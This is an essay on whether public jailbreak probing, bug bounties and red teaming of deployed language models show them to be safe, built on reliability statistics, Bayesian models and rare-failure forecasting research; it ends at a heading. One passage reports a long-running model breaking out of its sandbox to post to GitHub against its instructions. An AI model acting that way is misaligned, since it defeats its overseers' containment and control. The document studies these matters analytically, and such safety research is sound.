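# Public Probing of Deployed AI Systems as Evidence of Safety

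## What is the argument from public testing, and what would it prove?

Public probing is the deliberate search for failures in a deployed AI system by people outside the company that developed it. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, to carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and put filters around the models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent.

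Millions of people use the best-known AI models, and some of them deliberately try to make the models fail. The argument from public testing is that if so many people have tried and none has found a serious problem, there may be none to find. Safety engineers have debated a similar argument for decades, based on ordinary use instead of attacks. That argument is a good place to start because its mathematics is short and its weaknesses are well known.

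### Proven in use

A proven-in-use argument is the claim that a system is safe enough because it has run long enough without a serious failure. Its evidence is the operating history, a record of how much the system has been used in the field and what failures were seen. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that such arguments appear in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, and in the railway standard EN 50129. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls having to review one for the nuclear regulator. A company wanted to put its software into new American power reactors, arguing that the software had run for four or five decades and never failed.

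A run of uses without a failure can be used to estimate an upper bound on a system's failure rate. Suppose that every use fails with the same small probability p, whatever happened in earlier uses. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n reaches about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives the rule of three: after n uses without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the system is safe with probability 95%, which would also depend on what one had reason to believe beforehand.

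*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much driving would be needed to show that self-driving cars are safe. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, so a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. The distance needed also depends heavily on prior belief. Under a deliberately cautious Bayesian method, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

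Chatbots accumulate conversations much faster than cars accumulate miles. Three million conversations without a particular kind of failure would put that failure's rate below one in a million. But a service that handled a billion conversations a day could stay below that rate and still produce nearly a thousand such failures daily.

All of these numbers assume random, representative use of an unchanged system. The technical name for what the use must represent is the operational profile, which Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe as the inputs a program receives and their relative frequencies. With it, one can write the failure probability as a sum over all inputs x:

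failure probability = Σ P(x) · F(x)

P(x) is the share of uses in which input x occurs. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise (for a model whose answers vary between tries, it is a probability in between). F depends on the software and P depends on the users, so two groups can run the same program and see very different failure rates. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) bases its account of how to assess these models on this point. The formula also shows why a count of bugs is a poor guide to reliability. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults improves reliability less than removing one that causes a failure every five years.

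For past operation to count as "representative", Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, require the past and future profiles to be identical, and they use an example to show why similar profiles are not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it no longer does its job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If the combination never appeared in the operating history but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail there, however many failure-free hours the client can show. Ladkin and Littlewood also require perfect detection of failures, since the mathematics concerns every failure that happened, whether or not anyone noticed it.

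When a system changes, the count of failure-free hours also starts again from zero, unless someone can justify carrying over the old evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) compares two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours. One never failed. The other failed ten times, and its makers fixed each defect. Neither has a known defect at the end, but only the first record supports much confidence about the next 10,000 hours.

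Daniels and Tudor would go further and not use statistics for software at all. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without a fault from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, some 35,000 hours, and fail the next day. Squair (2013), in *RE : Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, likewise holds that hours of operation, whether a thousand or a million, have no bearing on safety, because software fails systematically, meaning that the same input in the same state always causes the same failure. Littlewood's side replies that nobody knows when the input that triggers the failure will arrive, and that this uncertainty is enough to justify using probability. The reply seems correct, but the inference then depends entirely on past conditions of use being representative of future ones. The leap-day program does not refute the rule of three, because its four years of use left out a day that future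 use would include.

Language models make all of these conditions hard to meet. Developers update them often, and people find new uses for them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the classical definitions to these models but restricts its method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. Once a model remembers earlier work or acts through a chain of tools, each outcome depends on the one before, so the simple formula no longer applies.

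### Who does the probing

People probe deployed models for different reasons. Hobbyists do it for the puzzle and for status among other hobbyists. Academics need publishable results, which favours techniques that work on several models. Bounty hunters follow the terms of a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, and have little reason to look for flaws it does not cover. Journalists want an output that will strike readers, which may not be the most dangerous one. Criminals want help with fraud or malicious software, and a working method is worth more to them while it stays secret. Rival companies examine each other's products and choose which findings to publish. Red teaming, in which people attack a system because someone has asked or hired them to, can involve any of these groups when a developer invites outsiders to take part.

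These groups choose inputs differently from ordinary users. An ordinary user encounters failures about as often as the operational profile would predict. A prober picks an input because it might fail, changes it after a near miss and tries again. Zhao would class this as debug testing, which seeks out failures so that somebody can remove them, as opposed to acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. A prober's attempts are not random draws, so the rule of three does not apply to them. Statisticians can correct for a biased choice of tests by reweighting the results, but only if they know how the testers chose, and a scattered public keeps no record of that.

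Frequency in ordinary use is also the wrong measure of risk when an adversary is involved. An input might come up by accident only once in a billion conversations, but anyone who knows it can use it whenever they want. Ladkin and Littlewood note the same about the maintenance mode, since a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually. A long, clean record of ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from misuse, which is why deliberate search looks so attractive as a supplement.

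### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument from public probing runs as follows.

1. If the system had a serious flaw, motivated people would probably have found it by now.
2. If someone had found it, the find would probably have become known.
3. No such find has become known.
4. So the system probably has no serious flaw.

The two "probablys" in the premises compound. If the first is 90% likely and the second 80%, the public would still not learn of a real flaw in 28 cases out of 100. The next section builds a probability model of how far the absence of reported flaws should then change anyone's opinion. The meaning of the conclusion depends on what counts as a serious flaw, and people who use the argument don't always make this clear.

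The most modest version concludes that the model resists misuse. In this version, a serious flaw is a jailbreak, or at worst a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The first premise is most plausible here because many probers want to find jailbreaks, can try from an ordinary account, and can usually see whether the model refused. The third premise is the problem, because people have published many jailbreaks.

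A second version of the argument concludes that the model does no serious harm to people who use it in good faith. Probers provide some evidence for this, but most of it has to come from the model's operating history. That evidence depends on somebody noticing the harm, and a person who acts on subtly wrong medical advice may never connect the advice with the outcome.

People can also use public testing to argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability, such as real competence in designing a pathogen. But to find such a capability, a tester must judge the model's answer as well as obtain it. Very few members of the public could tell a working design from a plausible failure, and those few have good reasons not to test the design.

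The most ambitious conclusion is that the model has no dangerous aims, meaning no tendency to work against human control when it gets the chance. A short conversation offers few such chances. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which only the company's staff could use at the time. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to the messaging service Slack, but it followed the benchmark's public instructions to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. To do so, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from reaching outside. Earlier models had given up at that barrier. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and later restored limited use. The behaviour bears on whether a model would work against human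 control, although it is not evidence of hostile aims, since the model was pursuing a task that people had given it. Members of the public could not have discovered it, because they had no access to this model and more chatting with the earlier ones would not have revealed it.

### Who holds the argument, and who rejects it

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of wide exposure as a way to make AI systems safer. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* defends "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, learning from its use and applying the lessons to the next one, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". An earlier OpenAI post reported that the company had learned far more about misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. The 2026 post on long-running models adds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

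This claim is weaker than the four-step argument and differs from it in kind. OpenAI argues that developers learn from failures in use, whereas the argument from public probing infers safety from the absence of failures. OpenAI also warns that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A developer can consistently believe that releasing a model teaches a great deal and that a year without reported failures proves little.

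A year without mishaps can justify some confidence about the next. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) shows that an assessor who is initially 90% sure a system has no dangerous design fault, and then sees a period without mishaps, may be about 94% confident of no mishap over a further period five times as long. This supports a cautious release that widens in stages, but only if good design and verification justify the initial 90% and the conditions of use stay the same. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises a related difficulty with OpenAI's policy. He says iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes, while some new systems may differ greatly from earlier ones.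 In the same article, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects to a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing systems until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Companies made the four-step argument about encryption long before chatbots. In the 1990s, they often offered prizes to anyone who could break their products. Schneier (1998), in the cryptography newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, summed up their reasoning as "We offered a prize to break the target, and no one did", and rejected the inference that the product was therefore secure. The designers of the FEAL cipher had run such a contest in the mid-1980s, and nobody won, but cryptographers later broke the cipher repeatedly.

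Yet Schneier still counted survival under attack as evidence. In the same essay he writes, "The true measure of trustworthiness is how much analysis has been done", and argues that the ciphers people rightly trust have survived years of study by experts who found them interesting or saw them in wide use. So the disagreement is mostly about which failed attacks count in a system's favour, who must have attempted them, and how likely we would be to hear about a successful one.

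Schneier gives the example of a householder who offers $10,000 to the first person who breaks in and takes a book from the shelf. The money may go unclaimed because no competent burglar heard of the offer, or because those who did were busy. In either case, there was too little search effort, meaning the skill, time, money and computing power that people spend on looking. Counting the participants does not show whether the effort was sufficient, because ten people who each work for a hundred hours may all have tried the same things.

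Or someone who failed to get in through the window may have worked out how to forge the title to the house, a flaw the contest didn't cover. The unreached share is the probability that a flaw, if it exists, is, like this one, of a kind nobody is looking for or able to test. More effort of the same sort doesn't reduce it.

The last possibility is that someone did find a flaw but kept it secret to exploit later, when there was more to gain. How likely this is depends on the reporting share, the probability that someone who finds the flaw tells the public or the developer. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply to Schneier's essay on the cypherpunks mailing list, raised this as a separate objection: "a breaker is not likely to tell". Some of the people able to win such a contest would gain more by waiting until the product had shipped and exploiting the flaw then.

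## When is deliberate search stronger evidence than ordinary use?

A prize for finding a flaw may go unclaimed even though the flaw exists, because people searched too little, because they couldn't reach the flaw, or because someone found it and kept it secret. A short probability model can combine these three possibilities to give the probability that a deployed system has a particular flaw that nobody has publicly reported.

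### The probability of silence

Let h be the probability, before any testing, that the flaw exists. Suppose that it does. With probability u, the unreached share, no search will reach it and no report will come. With probability 1 − u it is within reach. Searchers would then expect to hit it λ times, where λ (the expected finds) is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. If the attempts are numerous, independent and individually unlikely to succeed, the chance that all of them miss is e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. Only a share s of the finds, the reporting share, becomes known. The expected number of reports is λs, and the chance of no report is e^(−λs). Adding the two ways in which a real flaw can go unreported gives

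m = u + (1 − u)e^(−λs)

If the flaw does not exist, nobody reports it (the model ignores false alarms). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the flaw exists, given that nobody has reported it:

hm / (1 − h + hm)

The same result is simpler in odds, because silence multiplies the odds of a flaw by m. Silence is hardly any evidence against the flaw when m is close to 1, and it almost rules the flaw out when m is close to 0.

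Suppose an assessor starts at h = 0.5, and ordinary use triggers the flaw once in 10¹² conversations. A billion ordinary conversations then give λ = 0.001. Even if users would notice and report every failure, a clean record lowers the probability of the flaw only from 50% to about 49.98%. If skilled people instead make a million attempts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the flaw, then λ = 10. With u = 0 and s = 1, a clean record now lowers the probability to about 0.005%. Ordinary use would need ten trillion conversations to match this, or 27 years at a billion a day.

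In this example, one skilled attempt provides as much evidence as ten million ordinary conversations, entirely because it is more likely to trigger the flaw. Someone trying to find a failure adds no more evidence than an ordinary user if their attempts have no bearing on the flaw.

### A floor that effort cannot lower

The 0.005% figure depends on the generous assumption that every flaw is within reach and every finder reports. If 30% of flaws are out of reach (u = 0.3), the probability after the same million attempts is about 23%. If, in addition, only one finder in ten reports (s = 0.1), it is about 36%.

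More searching can make up for a low reporting share. Ten times as many attempts would bring λs back to 10, provided that finders decide independently whether to speak. (If everyone able to find the flaw has the same reason to hide it, extra attempts by the same people bring no extra reports.) But no amount of searching makes up for the unreached share. As λs grows, e^(−λs) shrinks to nothing, m falls to u, and the probability of a flaw settles at

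hu / (1 − h + hu)

With h = 0.5 and u = 0.3, this floor is 0.15/0.65, or 23%. The million attempts had already reached it, so a billion more would not lower the probability further. Silence can lower the odds of a flaw by at most a factor of 1/u, which here is 3.3. An assessor who starts at 50% can get below 1% only by believing that u is no more than about 1%.

Ordinary use has no such floor on m for accidental failures, as long as future use resembles past use, because it eventually produces every input that ordinary use can produce. A long operating history can therefore be stronger evidence than even an unlimited search. If u = 0.3, search can never reduce m below 0.3, but ordinary use reduces it to 0.3 once the expected number of encounters with the failure reaches about 1.2. A billion conversations without a reported failure are therefore stronger evidence than any amount of such searching,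 provided that the trigger comes up more often than about once in 830 million conversations and that users would notice and report the failure. Search is stronger evidence when the trigger is much rarer or when an adversary can choose the input.

The model also treats λ as known, which it never is. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 1 or 19. The average is still 10, but m is now the average of e^(−1) and e^(−19), about 0.18. With u = 0 and s = 1, the probability of a flaw is then about 16% instead of 0.005%. Nearly all of that comes from the case where the search was weak (λ = 1). Someone who cites a large search effort as evidence needs to show that λ is unlikely to be small, which is harder than showing that it is large on average.

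### Learning where to look

The worked example assumes that a skilled attempt is far more likely to succeed than a random one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind measured such an advantage in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They tested agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error, in two simulators. One drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS and earned rewards for moving forward without crashing. Each episode started on a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The other controlled a humanoid body in the physics simulator MuJoCo and had to keep it standing. It started each episode in a random standing pose and failed if its head dropped below a set height.

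The researchers guided the search with a second network, trained to predict which starting conditions would make the humanoid agent fail. The finished agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so even running it for as long as its whole training, which took fewer than 300,000 episodes, would have produced almost no failures to learn from. They instead trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen much more often. The predictor's inputs were the starting condition and the stage of training, and the researchers then applied it to the finished agent. To search, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this with a new batch until the agent failed.

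The comparison covered five driving agents and five humanoid agents. For the median driving agent, random testing would take about 1,000 episodes on average to find a crash, while the guided search took five. For the median humanoid agent, the figures were 110,000 and 33. The median speed-up was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The humanoid search took six minutes instead of 77 hours, though training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

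An assessor can put these rates directly into the model. Suppose the assessor starts with a 50% probability that a humanoid agent has a weakness like the median agent's. A hundred random tests without a fall would lower that probability only to 49.98%, while a hundred guided tests without a fall would lower it to below 5%.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Thirty-six versions never fell in the random tests, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among them. Guided testing led to a choice that was more than three times as robust.

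This approach depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the final agent fails in a new way, the predictor has no data that would direct tests there. The team had a similar problem with a simpler method, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For one humanoid agent, this method found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those exact cases but still fell in others. Rerunning old jailbreaks on an updated model may miss failures for the same reason.

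### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A guided search picks dangerous cases far more often than they arise in use, so its raw failure rate is much too high. Importance sampling corrects for this. In the formula for the failure probability, Σ P(x) · F(x), P(x) is the frequency of input x in real use. A tester who draws inputs with different frequencies, Q(x), can still estimate the same sum, because

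Σ P(x) · F(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · F(x)

The tester gives each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x) and averages over all the tests. Suppose one kind of input makes up a millionth of real use but a tenth of the tests, so each failure on it has a weight of 1/100,000. If 1,000 tests produce five such failures and no others, the estimated failure rate in use is 5 × (1/100,000)/1,000, or one in 20 million.

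The method works only if Q(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail in real use. If the tester never draws from some failing region, the sum omits that region and the estimate is too low, with nothing in the data to reveal the error. A very small chance of drawing from the region technically meets the condition but does not help much. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Most batches of tests miss the region and give too low an estimate, but occasionally a batch hits it and a single failure with an enormous weight dominates the estimate.

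Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor to estimate the failure rate. They drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, which would be the most efficient rule if the predictor were perfect. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 driving tests instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid tests instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a first failure. One likely reason is that a search can stop at the failure that is easiest to find, while an estimate has to account for all failures.

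Public probing has no known Q, so its silence has to go through the cruder model with u, λ and s.

### Paying people to beat a classifier

People searching for errors can also choose where to look, and payment affects that choice. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid online workers to find errors in two classifiers that screened web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. A classifier that catches 95% of those pages therefore misses fewer than one page in every 20,000, and someone checking pages at random would have to read more than 20,000 on average to find one miss. The researchers most wanted pages that a classifier had wrongly passed with high confidence. The usual quality checks rarely find these because they concentrate on pages with uncertain scores.

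The researchers needed several tries to get the payments right. In the first version, workers earned a flat bonus for any page that the classifier got wrong, but they had to wait for human judges to confirm each error and could not tell how they were doing. The researchers then showed them the classification immediately. Workers responded by collecting the easiest errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, and some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong. The final version set a separate task for each type of error and paid up to 50 cents a page, with higher payments for errors made with higher confidence.

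Under those terms, the hate-speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across its confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifiers had been fully confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found. Because workers could check a page against the classifier before submitting it, the percentages for submitted pages exclude any pages they tried and discarded, so they are not success rates per attempt.

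Attenberg and colleagues then checked whether the workers and the sampling had found the same kind of error. They trained new classifiers on the pages from one method and tested them on pages from each. A classifier trained on the workers' finds did well on their other finds, which suggests that the workers had found systematic gaps rather than isolated oddities. It did poorly on the errors from sampling, and a classifier trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' finds. Each method missed errors that the other found, so a firm that relied only on paid workers would have missed many of the errors in an ordinary sample.

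### Forecasting rare failures in language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to language models. The simplest approach stays close to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has an unreleased model write a new one. Its forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave after release were off by a median factor of 1.5. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), compares this method with a set of prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, and the selected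 prompts 54%.

Representative use is the better guide to how often fairly common failures will happen, but it is less useful for rare ones. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and says that finding a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations still takes adversarial testing. Even for failures more common than that limit, the forecast for one behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

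Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get past this limit in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by using queries that have not yet caused a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses on one try may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being studied. If a model has refused two queries every time so far, a simple count of failures is the same for both, even if one query's elicitation probability is 1% and the other's is one in a billion.

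The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score increases. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate the worst query in a much larger deployment. In forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the misuse estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. This method uses near misses from the finished model as its signal, whereas Uesato and colleagues needed weaker agents to get one.

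Near misses are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. An innocent paraphrase of one request also raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. One refusal is therefore weak evidence about a request and even weaker evidence about its paraphrases, so λ is very hard to estimate for a crowd of people who each tried something once.

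Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate such small chances without millions of samples. They build an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample answers from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They also mix some of the original model's word choices into the copy so that it can give any answer the original could. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. Yang and colleagues adjust the copy's weights instead, and on two fairly small models they estimated events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where they could best check the answers, the average efficiency gain for events rarer than one in ten million was more than 800 times, after accounting for training. Both methods need access to the model's weights. Both also start from a fixed request, so they can show what that request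 might produce but not whether somebody will think of a worse one.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that varies the request and needs only a customer's access. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, tries similar prompts and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, six rounds reach events with a probability of one in a million, because the probabilities multiply. The method found extremely long responses in all twelve models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It needs a graded measure, such as length, to show whether the search is getting closer, and many harms have no obvious measure of this kind. The probabilities also apply to artificial prompts, and the paper warns against treating them as rates in deployment.

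Guided methods can also fail without any visible sign. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models and outputs whose true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, methods that searched through possible inputs often found no trigger and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Anyone who infers safety from an unsuccessful search risks the same error, usually without a known true value to check against.

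Finding some examples of a failure doesn't guarantee good coverage either. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew a billion responses from a small model to learn how often it showed certain simple behaviours, such as using a profane word, and what the real examples looked like. They then tested methods for producing such examples with less computing. Writing special instructions for the model took little computing, but the resulting examples remained a poor match for the real ones however much computing the researchers added. Training on real examples eventually produced a better match, after about a million runs of the model, but the methods were supposed to avoid collecting rare examples by brute force.

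The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues also has an unreached share, because it assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source and that adversaries do not adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that a test set can miss a kind of input just because it is rare. If one prompt in a hundred million is likely to get past a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test scores then describes only the common prompts, and the forecast is too low. On real prompts marked as toxic, it was too low for all eleven models they tested, although a curved tail can also cause this. No forecasting method can fix this if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore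 retrain the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments, but only someone who can retrain the model can do this.

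## How should the amount of public testing be measured?

To use the probability model, an assessor needs a value for λ, the expected number of times that searchers would hit a flaw within their reach. The time since a model's release and its number of users are poor guides to λ, though they are the easiest figures to get. A model can be available for a year, or have a hundred million people using it for homework and email, while hardly anyone attacks it.

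Engineers have a milder version of this problem with accidental failures. A nuclear reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong in the reactor, so its failures are better counted per demand than per year. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, use this example to show that time in reliability work always stands for some kind of stress on the system. They argue that time rarely does so for deliberate attacks, because a system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it.

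### Effort to breach

Littlewood and colleagues proposed replacing time to failure with effort to breach. If E is the effort that attackers spend before the next breach, then

R(x) = P(E > x)

is the probability that the system withstands attacks with a total effort of x. Effort includes money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability. It also includes preparation away from the target. Someone might spend weeks developing a jailbreak on a model that runs on their own computer, then try it once on a commercial one. The company would see a single attempt. Even a bribe to an employee counts as effort, and its chance of success depends on its size, although paying it takes no time at all.

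An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach within a year also needs to estimate how much effort attackers will spend in that year. For example, if a model starts handling people's bank accounts, more criminals may try to break it, making a breach more likely even if the model is as hard to break as before.

The simplest assumption is that every unit of effort has the same chance of success, so that R(x) falls exponentially, as e^(−λ) does in the probability model. Littlewood and colleagues saw two reasons to doubt this. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which makes later effort less productive, but they also learn from their failures, which makes it more productive. These effects might cancel out, but nobody had the data to tell. It is also unclear whether R(x) ever falls to zero. Some systems might withstand any amount of effort, either because they have no flaw or because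 the flaw is in the unreached share.

It is also unclear how to add up the efforts of different attackers. If they are all alike and succeed independently, only their total hours matter, so a thousand people who spend an hour each are equivalent to one person who spends a thousand hours. But if a flaw takes 40 hours of continuous work to find, the thousand people will not find it. People who share their failures, however, can achieve more than the same people working separately. For example, an attacker who has ruled out half of all possible passwords can sell the list, which leaves the buyer with only half the work.

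### Copied attempts

Most people who try a jailbreak probably didn't invent it. Suppose a model has a flaw and each distinct technique has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. If a million people each try a different technique, the expected number of techniques that work, λ, is 1,000, and somebody will almost certainly succeed. If they all choose from the same 100 published prompts, λ is only 0.1, and there is a 90% chance that all million attempts fail. If they all copy one prompt, the chance that they all fail is 99.9%, the same as for one person trying it once.

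Repeating a prompt to a language model gives slightly more evidence than trying it once, because the model can answer differently each time. But repetition tests only that variation, so it will not reveal a flaw that testers could find only by trying a different approach.

People's attempts also overlap without copying, since they read the same forums and papers. If 100 people each pick one of 100 techniques at random, together they will try about 63, whereas assigning each person a different technique would cover all 100. Littlewood and colleagues raised the possibility of such "forced diversity" among cooperating attackers, borrowing the term from work on software that separate teams write in deliberately different ways. The number of distinct techniques is thus a better measure of public testing than the number of participants, although people may disagree about when two prompts use the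 same technique.

### Money, hours and computing power

Nobody can observe search effort directly, so assessors have to use indirect measures. The size of a bounty is easy to look up, but it doesn't show how much work anyone did. A person who expects a 1% chance of winning $20,000 would lose money on average by putting in more than $200 worth of work. Others will work much longer out of curiosity or for prestige. An unclaimed bounty is better evidence if its organisers can show who took part and what they tried.

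Expert hours measure effort more closely, but counting them gives an hour from the best person in the field the same weight as an hour from someone still learning. A log of time spent on the target also leaves out earlier practice on other systems.

Computing time is a good measure of how many inputs an automated search has tried, but not of how well those inputs were chosen. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment with humanoid agents, random testing would look far more thorough than guided search if judged by computing time alone, even though guided search outperformed it.

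No single number is likely to capture all of this. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) discusses the same difficulty in testing AI products at Microsoft. The failure rate in an adversarial test depends on the attackers' knowledge, skill and strategy, and on how many interactions they are allowed. Palia, Gully and Brooks therefore treat red-teaming results as evidence about the particular search the testers carried out, and want anyone who relies on those results to state the assumed adversary and the test budget. Nobody has this information for most public probing.

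### Finding more flaws can leave a worse system

Public testing could also be measured by the number of flaws found, since developers can count their fixes. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) studied how this count relates to reliability. It compared debug testing, which looks for failures, with operational testing, which draws each input as often as it would occur in real use.

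Their model divides the inputs that cause failures into failure regions. A failure region is a set of inputs that one fix would correct. The researchers avoid speaking of "faults", because programmers can usually fix the same failures in many ways and two teams may therefore count different numbers of faults in one program. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, the chance that an input from real use falls in it, and a detection rate dᵢ, the chance that a debug test does. If testers notice every failure and fix the whole region each time, the expected failure probability after T tests is

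debug testing: Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

operational testing: Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ

With one region, debug testing is better whenever d is greater than q. With several regions, the result depends on which regions the testers tend to hit. If they are good at finding regions that hardly matter in use, they can keep finding and fixing failures with little benefit, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare".

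*Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) gives a small example of a program that might contain any of 52 flaws. Each of the ten large flaws has a 10% chance of being present and, if present, causes a failure in 8% of uses. Each of the 42 small flaws has a 50% chance of being present and, if present, causes a failure in 0.1% of uses. On average, the untested program contains one large flaw and 21 small ones, and fails in about 10% of uses. The debug tester knows where every possible flaw would be, but not which flaws are large, and checks these places one by one in random order.

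The debug tester's first test has a 42% chance of finding a flaw, compared with 10% for an operational test. After 32 tests, debug testing has removed a calculated average of 13.5 flaws and operational testing only 1.6, but the debug-tested program still fails more often.

| Tests | Average failure rate after debug testing | Average failure rate after operational testing | Chance that a large flaw remains after debug testing | Chance that a large flaw remains after operational testing |
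|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 33% | 6.8% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 48 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 1.9% |

Debug testing has the better average after 40 tests and removes every flaw after 52. But even after 48 tests, it is about three times as likely as operational testing to have left a large flaw. Real testers don't have a complete map of possible flaws, so they can't count on debug testing to catch up with operational testing.

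In the same model, searching for bugs yields no defensible failure rate, because the share of debug tests that fail depends on the detection rates and the failure rate in use depends on the qᵢ. The testers' results don't show how the two are related. Frankl and colleagues conclude that even if debug testing did make a program extremely reliable, it could not demonstrate that reliability.

For misuse, the relevant qᵢ would be how often attackers exploit each flaw, weighted by the resulting harm. Nobody knows these figures in advance either. A developer who has fixed 500 jailbreaks that produce rude jokes may have done less for safety than one who has fixed a single jailbreak that produces help with a weapon.

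### Testing as species discovery

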